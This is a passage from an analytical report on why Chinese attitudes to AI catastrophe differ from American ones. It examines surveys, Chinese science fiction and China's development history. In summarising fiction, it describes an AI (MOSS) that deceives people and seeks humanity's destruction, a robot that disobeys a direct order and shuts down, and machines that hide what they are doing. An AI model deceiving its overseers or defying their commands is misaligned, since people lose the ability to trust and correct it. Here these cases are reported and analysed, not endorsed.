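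The African American results give the theory mixed support. Ge and colleagues expected this group to fall between the other two, because earlier research suggested that African Americans draw on both cultural models. They did so on connection and on the nine choices, but they did not differ significantly from European Americans on control or on the pilot's arrow pictures. So the two American groups wanted clearly different amounts of connection with AI, even though the pilot had found no significant difference between them. The pilot may have been too small to detect one, or something other than cultural models may explain the difference in desired connection.

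A better test would put the pictures and the AI questions in one survey. If cultural models are the cause, the Chinese–American gap should shrink when we compare people who chose the same picture. Another test would compare the rice and wheat regions, which share a government, a school system and much of the news. People from rice regions should want more connection with AI than people from wheat regions.

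### Risk and benefit in Germany and China

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, asked 60 people from China and 52 from Germany about 71 things that AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and how good or bad they were overall. The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought these developments were. But when the answers were converted to a scale from −100 to +100, the Chinese participants saw less risk than the Germans (an average of 3.5 against 18.4) and more benefit (21.5 against 7.1). Their overall judgement averaged +19.7, compared with −11.9 among the Germans.

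Brauner and colleagues then calculated how the ratings of risk and benefit predicted the overall judgement of each statement. Leaving out a small interaction that was not significant, the results were roughly:

China: overall value = 10 − 0.463 × risk + 0.484 × benefit

Germany: overall value = −10 − 0.337 × risk + 0.715 × benefit

A point of risk cancelled out almost a full point of benefit in the Chinese sample, but less than half a point in the German one. So the Chinese respondents gave risk more weight relative to benefit, which counts against the idea that Chinese optimists ignore danger. About 20 of the 32 points between the two samples' overall judgements come from different starting points. The Chinese respondents would lean about 10 points in favour of a statement they considered neither risky nor useful, and the Germans about 10 points against it. Brauner and colleagues suspect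 that trust in government may explain some of the Chinese goodwill, but they did not measure that trust.

These equations describe the average ratings of 71 statements, so they may not describe how any individual weighs risk against benefit. The samples are also far from representative of either country. The researchers recruited through their own social networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and family. Most of the Chinese respondents were women with university degrees. Because each person gave many ratings, samples like these can show that two groups of acquaintances differ a lot on average, but not how much China and Germany differ or that culture is the cause.

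It is even weaker evidence about single statements, which is unfortunate, because three of them are directly about the subject of this report.

| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood, China | Likelihood, Germany | Personal risk, China | Personal risk, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −37 | 0 | +7 | +70 |
| considers humans as a threat | −23 | −41 | +6 | +41 |
| destroys humanity | −19 | −54 | +14 | −21 |

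The Chinese respondents thought loss of control was less likely and much less risky than the Germans did, but they thought the destruction of humanity was more likely and riskier. Someone could therefore make the Chinese respondents look either calmer or more alarmed than the Germans by quoting only one of these results.

Only about a dozen people in each country rated each statement, and their answers varied so much that two averages would have to differ by nearly 50 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 71 statements and four ratings of each, about 14 differences would pass that test by chance. The German figure for personal risk from the destruction of humanity is below neutral, which suggests that some respondents were rating how likely it was, or answering carelessly.

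Brauner and colleagues also describe a 2022 comparison of German and Chinese samples, by Sindermann and others, which measured acceptance of AI separately from fear of it. The Chinese sample was more accepting, but the two did not differ in fear, which supports the idea that hope and dread can vary separately. They also cite a survey of 20 countries, published by S. Wang in 2025, in which age, gender and education explained attitudes to AI better than measures of national culture.

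### Trust in machines and friends

Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, asked 289 Chinese and 288 Americans how much they trusted various people, "embodied" AI such as robots, and "disembodied" AI such as chatbots. They registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as the one they predicted. They expected Chinese participants to trust embodied AI about as much as friends or relatives, and Americans to trust it about as much as strangers.

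Neither prediction held. In both countries, people trusted AI less than their family and close friends, and more than strangers. But Chinese participants trusted robots and chatbots much more than ordinary friends and distant relatives, while Americans trusted robots only slightly more than these people and chatbots about as much. This comparison is shaky because the Americans' answers about ordinary friends and distant relatives were not very consistent with each other. The examples of robots also ranged from robotic vacuum cleaners to military robots, and trust in one is weak evidence of trust in the other.

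Studies of how warm and humanlike people find machines give conflicting results. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* reports that Chinese participants saw a service robot as more humanlike and warmer than Americans did, though no more competent. But *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024), which compared social media posts, found that Americans saw conversational agents such as chatbots as warmer and more competent than Chinese users did, even though they expressed less positive emotion about them than Chinese users did.

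Psychologists often attribute a Chinese or East Asian liking for machines to animism, the belief that things as well as people have spirits or souls. Yam and colleagues set out this explanation but acknowledge that direct comparisons of East and West have produced mixed results, with some showing the opposite pattern. Results from Japan and South Korea, which a later section discusses, are also mixed. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a ten-country study that did not include China, Japanese and South Korean users saw AI as less humanlike than Brazilian or Nigerian users did, and resembled American and German users. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* cites a review of 50 studies in which Japanese and Korean people viewed robots less positively than Westerners did.

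### From wanting connection to not fearing catastrophe

Yam and colleagues use a psychological version of the harmony explanation to link these findings to fear. They argue that people who set humans above everything else will treat machines as a rival out-group that threatens their jobs and their sense of being special. This is a reasonable account of unease about robots at work, but like Bing Song's argument, it deals more with wounded pride than with the fear of being killed.

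Ge and colleagues asked about ideal AI, which is presumably safe. A Chinese respondent might want AI to have autonomy and also think that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous AI safe. Similarly, most parents would like a babysitter who shows initiative and bonds with the children, without being willing to leave the children with a stranger.

Fear might also cause these preferences rather than result from them. People who are afraid of AI have a reason to think control is important. If Chinese respondents are less afraid for some unrelated reason, such as confidence in their government, they would rate control as less important even if their ideas about the self were the same as Americans'.

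An experiment by Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), reported in *Suspicious of AI?*, comes closest to testing this step. The 400 participants in the United States and 397 in China read about a shopping AI, with descriptions that varied in how independently it operated and whether its interests matched its users'. Zhao and colleagues then measured belief in conspiracy theories about AI. Half of these theories had human villains, and in the other half AI itself was plotting, for example by collecting information to control humanity.

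The Americans believed these theories more, partly because they worried more about privacy. But describing the AI as more autonomous made people more suspicious, and the researchers found no significant difference between the countries in the size of this effect, although they had predicted a larger one in the United States. If Chinese people were at ease with autonomous machines as such, the description should have bothered them less. (It did register more strongly with the Chinese participants, so they may have reacted less to a given amount of perceived autonomy.)

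Conflicting interests produced a bigger difference between the two groups. Whether the AI shared its users' interests accounted for 14% of the variation in suspicion among Chinese participants and about 1% among Americans. Part of this gap may again be because the Chinese participants noticed the description more. Still, the result suggests that Chinese openness to AI depends on the AI sharing its users' interests. Most warnings of catastrophe are based on the fear that a powerful AI will not. The experiment is only indirect evidence about that fear, though, because a person can expect AI to cause a disaster without believing that it is plotting one.

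Wanting less control over AI could also make loss of control more likely. If users prefer assistants that act without asking, companies will build more of them, and there will be more systems that people might be unable to stop. Those users could know the risk and accept it for convenience or companionship. This is only a possibility, because Ge and colleagues say they do not know whether the preferences they measured predict how people behave with AI.

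Even if cultural models reduce fear, the effect is probably modest. The Chinese and European American answers to the arrow pictures differed by about 0.67 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average). If choosing a more interdependent picture goes with less fear of catastrophe at a correlation of 0.3, which is fairly generous for a link between a general outlook and a specific opinion, the expected gap in fear would be 0.67 × 0.3, or about 0.2 standard deviations. In a YouGov poll, 44% of Americans said extinction from AI was likely, so a gap of that size would put the Chinese figure at about 36%. Doubling the effect, to allow for the crudeness of a single picture, would lower the figure to 29%, still well above the 17% of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities who worried that AI could threaten humanity.

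## Does Chinese science fiction lack stories of robot apocalypse, and would that matter?

Chinese science fiction probably contains fewer robot uprisings than American science fiction, but it has many dangerous machines, including one in China's best-known series of science fiction films. There is little evidence that such stories make ordinary people in either country afraid of AI.

Selina Xu, who leads research on China and AI policy for the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, sets out the science fiction explanation in *The People’s Republic of Techno-Optimists* (The Ideas Letter, 2026). She writes that Chinese authors have been preoccupied for more than a century with China using technology to become a superpower, and that recent blockbusters such as *The Wandering Earth* celebrate science, huge engineering projects and collective effort in the face of extinction. When Americans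 think of AI, by contrast, they picture the metal skeleton in *The Terminator* or the rogue AI in the latest *Mission: Impossible* films. Xu traces this fascination back to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818).

Fung and Etienne (2021) draw a sharper contrast in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, saying that robots are assistants and companions in the Chinese vision of the future but tend to be rebels in Western media. They blame the Western image on cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction set in a high-tech future where social order has broken down, and give *Blade Runner*, *The Matrix* and the television series *Black Mirror* as examples.

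None of these writers thinks that fiction alone explains Chinese calm about AI. Xu gives more weight to memories of poverty and national humiliation, and Fung and Etienne also point to trust in government and friendly news coverage. Xu adds that nobody should treat China's vision of AI as a monolith. But fiction can explain even part of this calm only if Chinese stories portray AI more kindly than Western ones do and stories change what people fear.

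### From Liang Qichao to *The Wandering Earth*

The history of the genre gives some support to Xu's claim about its content. In 1902 the reformer Liang Qichao, exiled in Japan after a failed attempt to modernise the Qing dynasty, began but never finished *The Future of New China*, which Xu says is arguably the first Chinese science fiction novel. It is set in 2062, when foreign heads of state have come to Nanjing for the fiftieth anniversary of the Chinese republic, and a descendant of Confucius lectures to visitors from all over the world, who understand Chinese.

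Reformers of that period wanted science fiction to educate people. Lu Xun, later the most celebrated Chinese writer of his time, thought ordinary readers would fall asleep over a scientific text but might absorb the science if it came with a plot. The novelist Fei Dao describes this view in an interview published with his story in *The Storytelling Robot* (Fei Dao and Ash, 2025).

After 1949 Chinese authors learned from Soviet science fiction and wrote mostly for children. Robots had become a theme by the early 1960s, according to *Integrating Humans with Machines* (2024). One story from that time, Xiao Jianheng's "A Strange Robot Dog", mentioned cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. The classic of the 1970s was *Little Smarty Travels to the Future* (1978), in which a robot called Iron Egg does the housework so that the mother can be a scholar. Virginia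 Conn, an expert on Chinese science fiction interviewed by the online magazine Domino Theory, reads it as a story about women's liberation.

The Communist Party then turned against the genre, condemning it as "spiritual pollution", the name of a campaign against foreign and unorthodox culture that began in 1983. According to Noema's *The Ancient Imagination Behind China’s AI Ambition*, AI researchers had already founded their national association in 1981, partly to separate AI from pseudoscience and science fiction.

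Chinese science fiction recovered as literature in the 1990s, and officials now favour it. According to Ferrario's *Beijing's new passion for science fiction*, the success of *The Wandering Earth* in 2019 led the authorities to make the genre part of their cultural strategy. Since 2020 China's academy of space technology has worked with the film regulator to give directors technical advice. The science fiction industry's revenue reached 126 billion yuan (about $18 billion) in 2025, but more than 60% of that came from video games and only about 4% from literature.

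Writers who wanted to make science attractive to children had little reason to write about machines that kill their inventors. The Chinese word for robot also has gentler origins than the English one. English took "robot" from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers rise up and wipe out humanity. The Chinese word, *jiqiren* ("machine person"), is older. According to *Back to "Reality"* (Huang Yafei, 2026), a review of a book by the literary scholar Cheng Lin, Cheng found that Chinese writers first used it for humanlike automata on show in Berlin around 1911.

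So for the period up to about 1980, the picture of harmless Chinese robots is broadly right. Fung and Etienne try to extend it by arguing that China's isolation before the 1980s kept out cyberpunk and other dark visions. This may hold for two of their examples, George Orwell's *1984* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But that isolation can't have kept out *Blade Runner* (1982), *The Matrix* (1999) or *Black Mirror* (2011), which they also cite, because these came out after China had opened up.

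If isolation had a lasting effect, we should find it among people who grew up before 1980, and younger people should be more afraid of AI. But most of the students Corvino and Li surveyed were born around 2000, and few of them saw AI as a threat to humanity.

### Dangerous machines in Chinese fiction

Two of the works that Xu cites as celebrations of Chinese strength contain alarming AIs. In *The Wandering Earth*, people build thousands of giant engines to push the planet away from a dying Sun, and an AI called MOSS runs the space station that travels with it. When the Earth seems lost, MOSS calculates that the rational course is to abandon everyone on it, and the heroes have to defeat MOSS to save the planet.

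The sequel (2023) goes much further. In a scene during the credits, MOSS reveals that it was responsible for several of the story's disasters, and that it considers destroying humanity the best way to preserve human civilisation. Ferrario describes both films as technological triumphalism with China in the lead, which is fair, because engineers save the world in each. But audiences also saw an AI that deceives people and seeks their destruction, for a reason that resembles textbook examples of badly specified goals.

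Xu's other example is Han Song's novel *2066: Red Star Over America* (2000), in which China has become a superpower and the United States has fallen into civil war. According to Nummi (2022), in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, China rose by submitting to Amando, an AI that plans everyone's life and looks after their happiness as well as it can. Amando proves useless when aliens arrive, and by 2126, when the narrator looks back on these events, civilisation is gone. Amando doesn't cause the catastrophe, but a country that has handed all its decisions to a machine has lost much of its control over its future, and the book doesn't seem to recommend doing so.

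Hao Jingfang, who has also written essays on AI, deals with the subject most directly. In "Humanity's Island", a spaceship captain, Kai Ke, returns to Earth after more than a century and finds it orderly, polite and strangely cold. Everyone has a brain chip connected to Zeus, a global network. The chips make people cleverer but suppress their emotions, and people obey Zeus completely. When Kai Ke objects, Zeus replies that free will was always an illusion and that people do whatever is most probable. Kai Ke takes some of the population to an island beyond Zeus's reach.

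Xiuqi Huang's doctoral thesis, *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other* (University of Edinburgh, 2024), compares Hao's stories with those of the American writer Isaac Asimov. Asimov's robots become more human as they develop. In "The Bicentennial Man" one has surgery to become biologically human, and most of the others protect people because Asimov gave them laws that require it. He called the fear of robots the "Frankenstein complex" and wrote partly to show that it was irrational. Hao's machines become less like us over time. Her superintelligences want data from people but have little other interest in them, and in "The Problem of Love" they think of human beings as statistics.

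In this pair, the American author is reassuring and the Chinese one is alarming. Two writers can't represent two countries, and the difference may have more to do with when they wrote than with their nationality. Hao's collection appeared in 2017, when AI had already become real and one year after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, whereas Asimov wrote most of his stories decades before anyone had a computer at home.

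Rebellious machines appeared in Chinese science fiction long before AlphaGo. In the satirical film *Dislocation* (1986), an official who is tired of meetings builds a robot double to attend them for him. The double grows fond of official life and stops obeying him, so he destroys it. In 1989 Liu Cixin, who later wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, finished an unpublished novel, *China 2185*, in which digital copies of a dead man stage an uprising inside the computer network and the government ends it by cutting the power. The copies have human minds, so they are not quite AI, but the plot is a loss of control followed by an emergency shutdown.

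Chinese science fiction also has friendly robots. *From fiction to reality* (Zhang Yage, 2026) describes LW31, the robot in *Living With Robots*, as clumsy, endearing and more like a roommate than a conqueror. The story won a Chinese Nebula award in 2023. Zhang contrasts it with Jiang Bo's *The Gate of Machines*, a darker book in which people and machines merge. In Xia Jia's "Tongtong's Summer", a little girl's injured grandfather gets a robot carer that a person operates remotely. Readers often take the story as a typical example of Chinese warmth towards AI, but it contains no artificial mind to fear. The grandfather later uses the same equipment to visit his friends.

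In Fei Dao's gentle story "The Storytelling Robot", a king who loves stories orders his scientists to build a robot that can invent them. He then commands the robot to tell him the most marvellous story in the world. It stops at the point where an invincible army charges at an unbreakable wall, because it calculates that the two possible endings are equally good. The king tells it to pick either one, but it refuses, citing his original order, and shuts down. The scientists restart it, but warn the king that it has developed something like a deeply held principle, that they don't know how, and that they can't remove the order without losing all the stories.

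Nobody gets hurt in the story. The king becomes fond of the robot and dies without hearing the ending, and the scientists then wipe the robot's memory and put it in a museum. But the robot is too complex for its makers to understand, has a principle that nobody gave it, and disobeys a direct command. An AI safety researcher would recognise these traits, and would notice that the story stays gentle because the robot wants something harmless, a perfect ending.

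### Are uprisings rarer in China?

Conn believes that robot uprisings appear much less often in Chinese science fiction than in American. She and Nathaniel Isaacson, another specialist in Chinese science fiction, connect the difference with American slavery, which they think makes Americans uneasy about handing household labour even to a machine. Isaacson adds that socialist China told a happier story, in which the state would free people from housework so they could join the productive labour force.

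The slavery argument fits the idea of a robot as an unpaid servant who might want revenge, but it fits the wider history less well. Čapek was Czech and Shelley was English, and their stories frightened audiences before Hollywood made any films about robots rebelling. Chinese history also has plenty of servants and peasant revolts for an author to draw on.

Conn's impression carries weight because she knows the literature, but it hasn't been properly tested. A proper test would take, say, every AI story in the leading magazines of both countries since 2000 and count how many end with machines turning on people. Without such a count, anyone can support either view by choosing titles that fit it. Existing surveys of the field describe types rather than frequencies. Bao and Chen (2024), in *Robot Narratives and Ethical Constructions in Chinese Online Science Fiction*, identify five kinds of robot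 character in online novels. Huang Mingfen (2024), in *A Multi-dimensional Inspection of Intelligent Robot Narratives in Chinese Science Fiction Movies*, finds robots in many different roles.

The anthology *Artificial Gods* offers a small sample, with 14 stories about AI by 12 Chinese writers. According to SHINE's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future*, all the stories involve worries about a future with AI, though the machine may be "a powerful destroyer or an innocent creature". The editors evidently had no trouble finding anxious stories, though the book's title may have attracted them.

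Wu Yan, a leading historian of the genre, thinks its mood has changed over time. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions* summarises an online seminar where he spoke, which the institute and the University of Cambridge held in November 2020. In the older stories, Wu said, robots were educational and obedient servants. Between 1978 and 1983, writers began to ask what moral rules a machine should follow. Wei Yahua, for instance, wrote about a man who divorces his robot wife because she is too perfect and too obedient. Later generations worried about rebellious AI and "intentional camouflage", by which Wu apparently meant machines that hide what they are doing. Many recent stories, he said, are about competition between humans and the species that come after them.

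The novelists at the seminar sounded uneasy about AI. Baoshu found strong AI "other-worldly and dreadful" to write about. Fei Dao thought the values of humans and AI might diverge so far that they would find it extremely hard to trust each other or live together, and gave MOSS as his example. Alignment researchers have a similar worry. The seminar's other keynote speaker, the critic Sanfeng, preferred hopeful stories in which people and machines cooperate, but he recommended a Japanese novel as a model.

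Several speakers also doubted that Chinese science fiction has a separate character. Xia Jia said there was no essential "Chineseness", only China's particular experiences of modernising. Chen Qiufan said that a whole generation of Chinese authors started by imitating Western ones. Baoshu saw more differences, such as a grand sense of history and the importance of family lineage, though neither has much to do with whether robots rebel.

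Wu and Sanfeng each wrote a chapter for *Imagining AI*, a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal on how different cultures picture intelligent machines. According to the contents list at the bookseller Abbey's, Wu's chapter begins in the Spring and Autumn period, more than two thousand years before Čapek. Ancient China had stories of artificial people. In the Daoist classic *Liezi*, a craftsman presents a king with a mechanical man that sings and dances, until it winks at the royal concubines. The furious king wants to execute the craftsman, who takes the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood and glue. The king is delighted. An argument from tradition could use this tale either way, as an early story of a robot misbehaving or of a person accepting one.

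Editors' choices about what to translate may also give foreign readers a distorted picture of Chinese fiction. Huang's thesis quotes an interview with the editors of *The Way Spring Arrives*, a 2022 anthology in English. One of them, Yu Chen, said they had given up some wonderful stories that were clearly influenced by Hollywood films, because they wanted stories with an Asian background. That was a reasonable choice for an anthology, but it means readers can't conclude from the book that Chinese authors rarely write Hollywood-style stories.

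The American half of the contrast also needs correcting. Xu's own list of American images includes *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with his operating system and there is no robot apocalypse. In *科幻亚类型“美国式科幻片”新论* (2020) ("A new account of the 'American-style science fiction film'"), the Chinese film scholar Nie Xinru argues that many American films separate technology from the people who use it, and blame the powerful people. Nie connects this with American optimism about technology, and so finds in American films the same trait that Xu finds in China.

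The evidence allows a narrower version of Xu's claim. Chinese authors seem to write less often about machines that rebel and kill their owners, and more often about what happens to families, feelings and freedom when machines are everywhere. Zhao Yao (2024), reviewing Chen Qiufan's collection *Algorithms for Life* in a Chinese journal, says that Chen is less interested in the threat from AI than in what should become of human beings under its influence. Cheng Lin recommends "everyday science fiction", set in the near future and in ordinary homes. Readers of such stories might be deeply uneasy about AI without imagining extinction, which is roughly how Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek sounded in September.

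### Do films make people afraid of AI?

In a passage quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), Paul Scharre, an American expert on autonomous weapons, wondered whether anyone would fear lethal machines if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. If such films create that fear, they have had many chances to do so in China. *Terminator Genisys* earned about $113 million there in 2015, more than the roughly $90 million it earned in the United States and Canada. Sanfeng said that it was hard to exaggerate the influence of *Black Mirror* on recent Chinese stories about AI. Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, complains in *阐释的偏差* ("Biased interpretation") that science fiction films have given the public needless expectations of AI or needless panic, which suggests that the Chinese public has been watching them.

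Americans have probably seen more of these films, and seen them younger. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS survey in which 81% of respondents had seen at least one film from a list that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. A comparable Chinese figure would be very useful, because exposure to these films could not explain much of the difference in attitudes to AI if that figure were, say, 60%, but might if it were 15%.

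The same paper mentions a survey by Cave and others, who presented British respondents with eight common stories about AI and found that most caused more concern than excitement. It is less clear whether that concern lasts, or affects how people answer pollsters' questions about real technology.

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, two American political scientists, tested something close to this in an experiment they describe on Good Authority, a politics website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they would have robots in mind when asked about the weapons. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

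The name made no difference to how much people opposed the weapons. Carpenter had found the same in an earlier analysis, and concluded that killer robots themselves scare people, whatever campaigners call them. Reminding people of films also made no significant difference in the sample as a whole. But people who had watched a great deal of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. When respondents explained their views in their own words, they talked about ethics and tactics, and few mentioned science fiction.

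Fung and Etienne cite this research as evidence that films shape public opinion, and quote the link between watching frightening films about armed AI and opposing autonomous weapons. That link appeared only among devoted fans, and could arise because people who already find intelligent machines sinister enjoy films about them. The effect of the reminder is better evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled who received it, but it shows only that films can bring a fear to mind in people who know them well.

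Autonomous weapons are also an imperfect stand-in for AI catastrophe, because a weapon can be horrible and still fully under control, killing exactly the people its owner wants dead. An experiment on loss of control might find that fiction has a stronger effect, since *The Terminator* depicts machines that have escaped human control.

On the generous assumptions that one American in ten is a devoted science fiction fan and that films raise the share of fans who think human extinction from AI is likely by 30 percentage points, the national figure would rise by 3 points. The apparent gap between YouGov's American respondents and the students in Beijing was 27 points, so fiction would account for about a ninth of it, even if Chinese fans had seen no films about killer robots.

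Earlier surveys offer two more reasons for doubt. Americans, like the Chinese students, ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, so nearly forty years of *Terminator* films had not moved it above natural disaster. And *The Wandering Earth II*, released in January 2023, earned about 4 billion yuan in Chinese cinemas, so tens of millions of people must have seen it. Yet Chinese answers to Ipsos were slightly more favourable to AI in 2024 than before the film. ChatGPT appeared at around the same time and could have masked some effect of the film, but the film plainly did not start a panic.

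### Stories as symptoms

Fiction could still be evidence of Chinese attitudes if it reflects them. Novelists live in the same society as everyone else, so we might expect a frightened society to produce frightening books. The lack of robot uprisings in Chinese fiction would then suggest that Chinese people are calm about AI, but it would not explain why. Writers on the subject often confuse evidence of calm with an explanation for it. Xu mostly treats stories as a sign of deeper concerns, which is the safer position.

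Books in China need official approval, so published fiction is hard to interpret even as a sign of attitudes. If pessimistic manuscripts go unpublished, the fiction that appears will be more optimistic than the writers are. Hua Li, a professor of Chinese literature whom Domino Theory interviewed, thinks that displays such as the dancing robots on the 2025 Spring Festival television gala encourage authors to write positively about robots, in line with government policy. Conn notes that technology companies also back a good deal of science fiction, citing *AI 2041*, which Chen Qiufan wrote with Kai-Fu Lee, an investor with large stakes in the technologies it describes.

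Censorship can't be the whole answer, though. The state-owned China Film Group helped to make *The Wandering Earth* and its sequel, which feature a murderous AI called MOSS. Officials seem comfortable with such an AI as long as Chinese engineers can deal with it. They would presumably be less comfortable with a film in which the Chinese government built the AI, ignored the warnings and was defeated by it.

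Fiction is most likely to have shaped attitudes among the people who build AI. Fei Dao said in 2013 that most Chinese readers of science fiction were at school or university, and that people tended to give it up when they started work. Fiction is therefore less likely to explain the opinions of 1.4 billion people than those of a few thousand engineers who spent their teens reading the magazine *Science Fiction World*. Pascale Fung, first author of the cyberpunk paper, decided to work on robots after reading about service robots and computer shopping in a children's book in the 1970s. Her case shows that a story can make someone want to build robots, but a person who wants to build them can also fear them.

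Researchers could look for the same pattern in engineers at Chinese and American laboratories by asking first what they read and watched at fifteen, then how likely they think a catastrophe is. If the explanation is right, Chinese engineers who grew up watching *The Matrix* should be more worried than colleagues of the same age who grew up with stories about friendlier robots. But the two groups might differ in other ways. For example, those who watched *The Matrix* might have better English, and so have seen more American arguments about AI. An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could randomly assign Chinese viewers to watch either the MOSS scene or a scene of engineers at work, then ask both groups about loss of control a month later.

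Optimistic stories and optimistic poll answers may also have the same cause. In a 2014 remark that Nummi quotes, Liu Cixin said that China was modernising rapidly, rather like the United States in the golden age of science fiction, around the 1940s, when Asimov began writing about reassuring robots. If he is right, both countries produced confident science fiction when they were growing fast, and the growth would explain Chinese confidence better than the fiction does.

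## Does China's experience of development explain its optimism about AI?

Of the three cultural explanations, the one based on China's recent history best explains why so many Chinese people welcome AI. It is a much weaker explanation of why they would doubt that AI could destroy humanity, since people who feel they can't risk stopping may still fear the outcome.

Developmentalism is the belief that economic and technological growth is a nation's top priority and necessary for its survival. In China it combines the fear of being weak among stronger countries with hope that comes from forty years of rising living standards. Writers who use it to explain attitudes to AI disagree about whether the hope or the fear matters more.

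### Falling behind and getting beaten

The fear of falling behind goes back to the Century of Humiliation, the Chinese name for the period of foreign invasion and unequal treaties from the Opium Wars to 1949. Zilan Qian writes in Asterisk that every Chinese pupil has to learn how the late Qing government closed the country off, missed the industrial revolution and lost to the Europeans and the Japanese. A common saying, "those who fall behind get beaten", sums up the lesson. Stalin said it in 1931, and Mao adapted it in 1956.

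Selina Xu, in The Ideas Letter, gives an example of how this history affects the way Chinese people hear American policy. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, talked about using chip exports to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The word "addicted" was a poor choice because China had fought two wars over opium.

Chinese reformers were blaming the country's weakness on its lack of technology long before Mao. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School describes Kang Youwei, who went into exile after the failed reforms of 1898 and travelled through Asia, Europe and the United States. Kang disagreed with the many contemporaries who blamed China's decline on its civilisation: "Why Europe is strong and China is weak has nothing to do with philosophy." He wanted the state to build a better navy and send students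 abroad to learn about industry and machinery.

Marxism later supplied the theory that a society's productive forces, meaning its tools, technology and skills, eventually change how the whole society is organised. Someone who accepts this will probably think people can direct technological change but not refuse it. They may also care a great deal about who owns the machines, as Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek did when he imagined a future of either communism or rule by a few companies. Deng Xiaoping treated technology as a productive force in its own right, and after 1978 relied on it to modernise agriculture, industry and defence.

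### Forty years of improvement

The hope has a simpler source in China's rapid development. According to Bequelin, the Chinese economy grew roughly a hundredfold between the late 1970s and the early 2020s, and output per person nearly fiftyfold. These figures are not quite consistent, since the population grew by only about half, but either would be extraordinary. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025. Many people went from cash to paying by phone without ever having a bank card.

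Xu met successful middle-aged technology entrepreneurs who remembered hunger, eating meat once a year and earning $10 a month as graduates. Xu thinks that AI feels to people with such memories like the next in a series of technologies, after the web browser and the smartphone.

China's experience of development is a better explanation than Zhuangzi or robot films, because people in China lived through it themselves. Most Americans of the same age lived through nothing like it. But people can control trains and phones, so forty good years with them are weak evidence about AI, which people might not be able to control.

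Chinese history also contains a warning against rushing. In 1957 Mao promised to overtake Britain, and the next year he began the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to catch up quickly that had villagers smelting steel in backyard furnaces. The campaigns that followed his promise killed tens of millions of people. Xu's entrepreneurs seem to have absorbed both lessons. Their strongest fear about AI was a return to poverty and chaos, which they thought China could bring about by adopting AI too fast or too slowly. So Chinese history can support more than one attitude to technology, and a good deal depends on which parts of it schools and officials stress.

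### The language of the AI plans

Officials mostly stress the danger of being late. The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, opens with the need to "seize the major strategic opportunity" and build a "first-mover advantage". It sets the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and ties this to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", the Communist Party's phrase for recovering from the humiliation.

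Eight years later, the State Council used more Marxist vocabulary. In its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI+ plan, it hoped for "revolutionary leaps for productive forces". The plan's main target is for the use of smart devices and AI agents to reach 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though journalists often report the first figure more broadly as AI reaching 70% of Chinese society. Officials evidently expect some workers to suffer, because the plan also calls for using AI to assess risks to employment and for steering innovation towards fields that create many jobs.

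A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts this "mission" narrative with a Western narrative of risk. The 2017 plan presents AI as a national project, which gives officials a reason to mobilise money and people. The White House's non-binding AI Bill of Rights of 2022 and the European Union's AI Act start from the harm AI might do, so they give officials grounds to restrict it. Drawing on conversations with 25 Australian, Chinese and American professionals, the commentary argues that the Western approach slows adoption by leaving institutions unsure what they are allowed to do. Some of the clinicians and teachers interviewed knew that people were using AI informally but didn't know whether their institutions permitted it.

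The contrast is real but overstated. The 2017 plan has a paragraph on risks to jobs, privacy and social stability, though not extinction, in which officials are told to "minimize risk". The commentary also compares an industrial strategy with a statement of rights and a law, and governments naturally write more about harm in laws and statements of rights. China has produced such documents too, including TC260's safety framework, and Xu reports that some experts consider its AI regulations the most burdensome in the world. Donald Trump, meanwhile, has promised that America will win the AI race, which also sounds like a mission. The wording of the plans does support the more modest conclusion that Chinese officials see risk as something to manage while development continues, and seldom as a reason to stop.

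### The layoffs and the last bus

Qian accepts that humiliation and growth both contributed to Chinese enthusiasm about AI, but she thinks this account omits the people who lost out from that growth and what everyone else learned from watching them.

In 1997 the government decided to consolidate its strategic enterprises and let the others restructure, merge or collapse. By the end of 1999 more than 24 million people had lost jobs in the state sector. The layoffs, known as *xiagang* ("stepping down from the post"), were worst in the northeast, the old centre of heavy industry. In Tiexi, a district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. They also lost a way of life, because the state work unit had provided their housing, medical care, pensions and childcare, and often their friends and spouses.

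The same reforms were making other people rich. Around the Pearl River Delta in the south, the economy grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Qian argues that because success was so visible elsewhere, many people concluded that only the lazy and useless had failed. The government offered the unemployed allowances, retraining and tax breaks, but the money was often too little or never arrived. In one city, an official embezzled subsidies meant for 556 workers. People learned to adapt at once because nobody would rescue them if they didn't.

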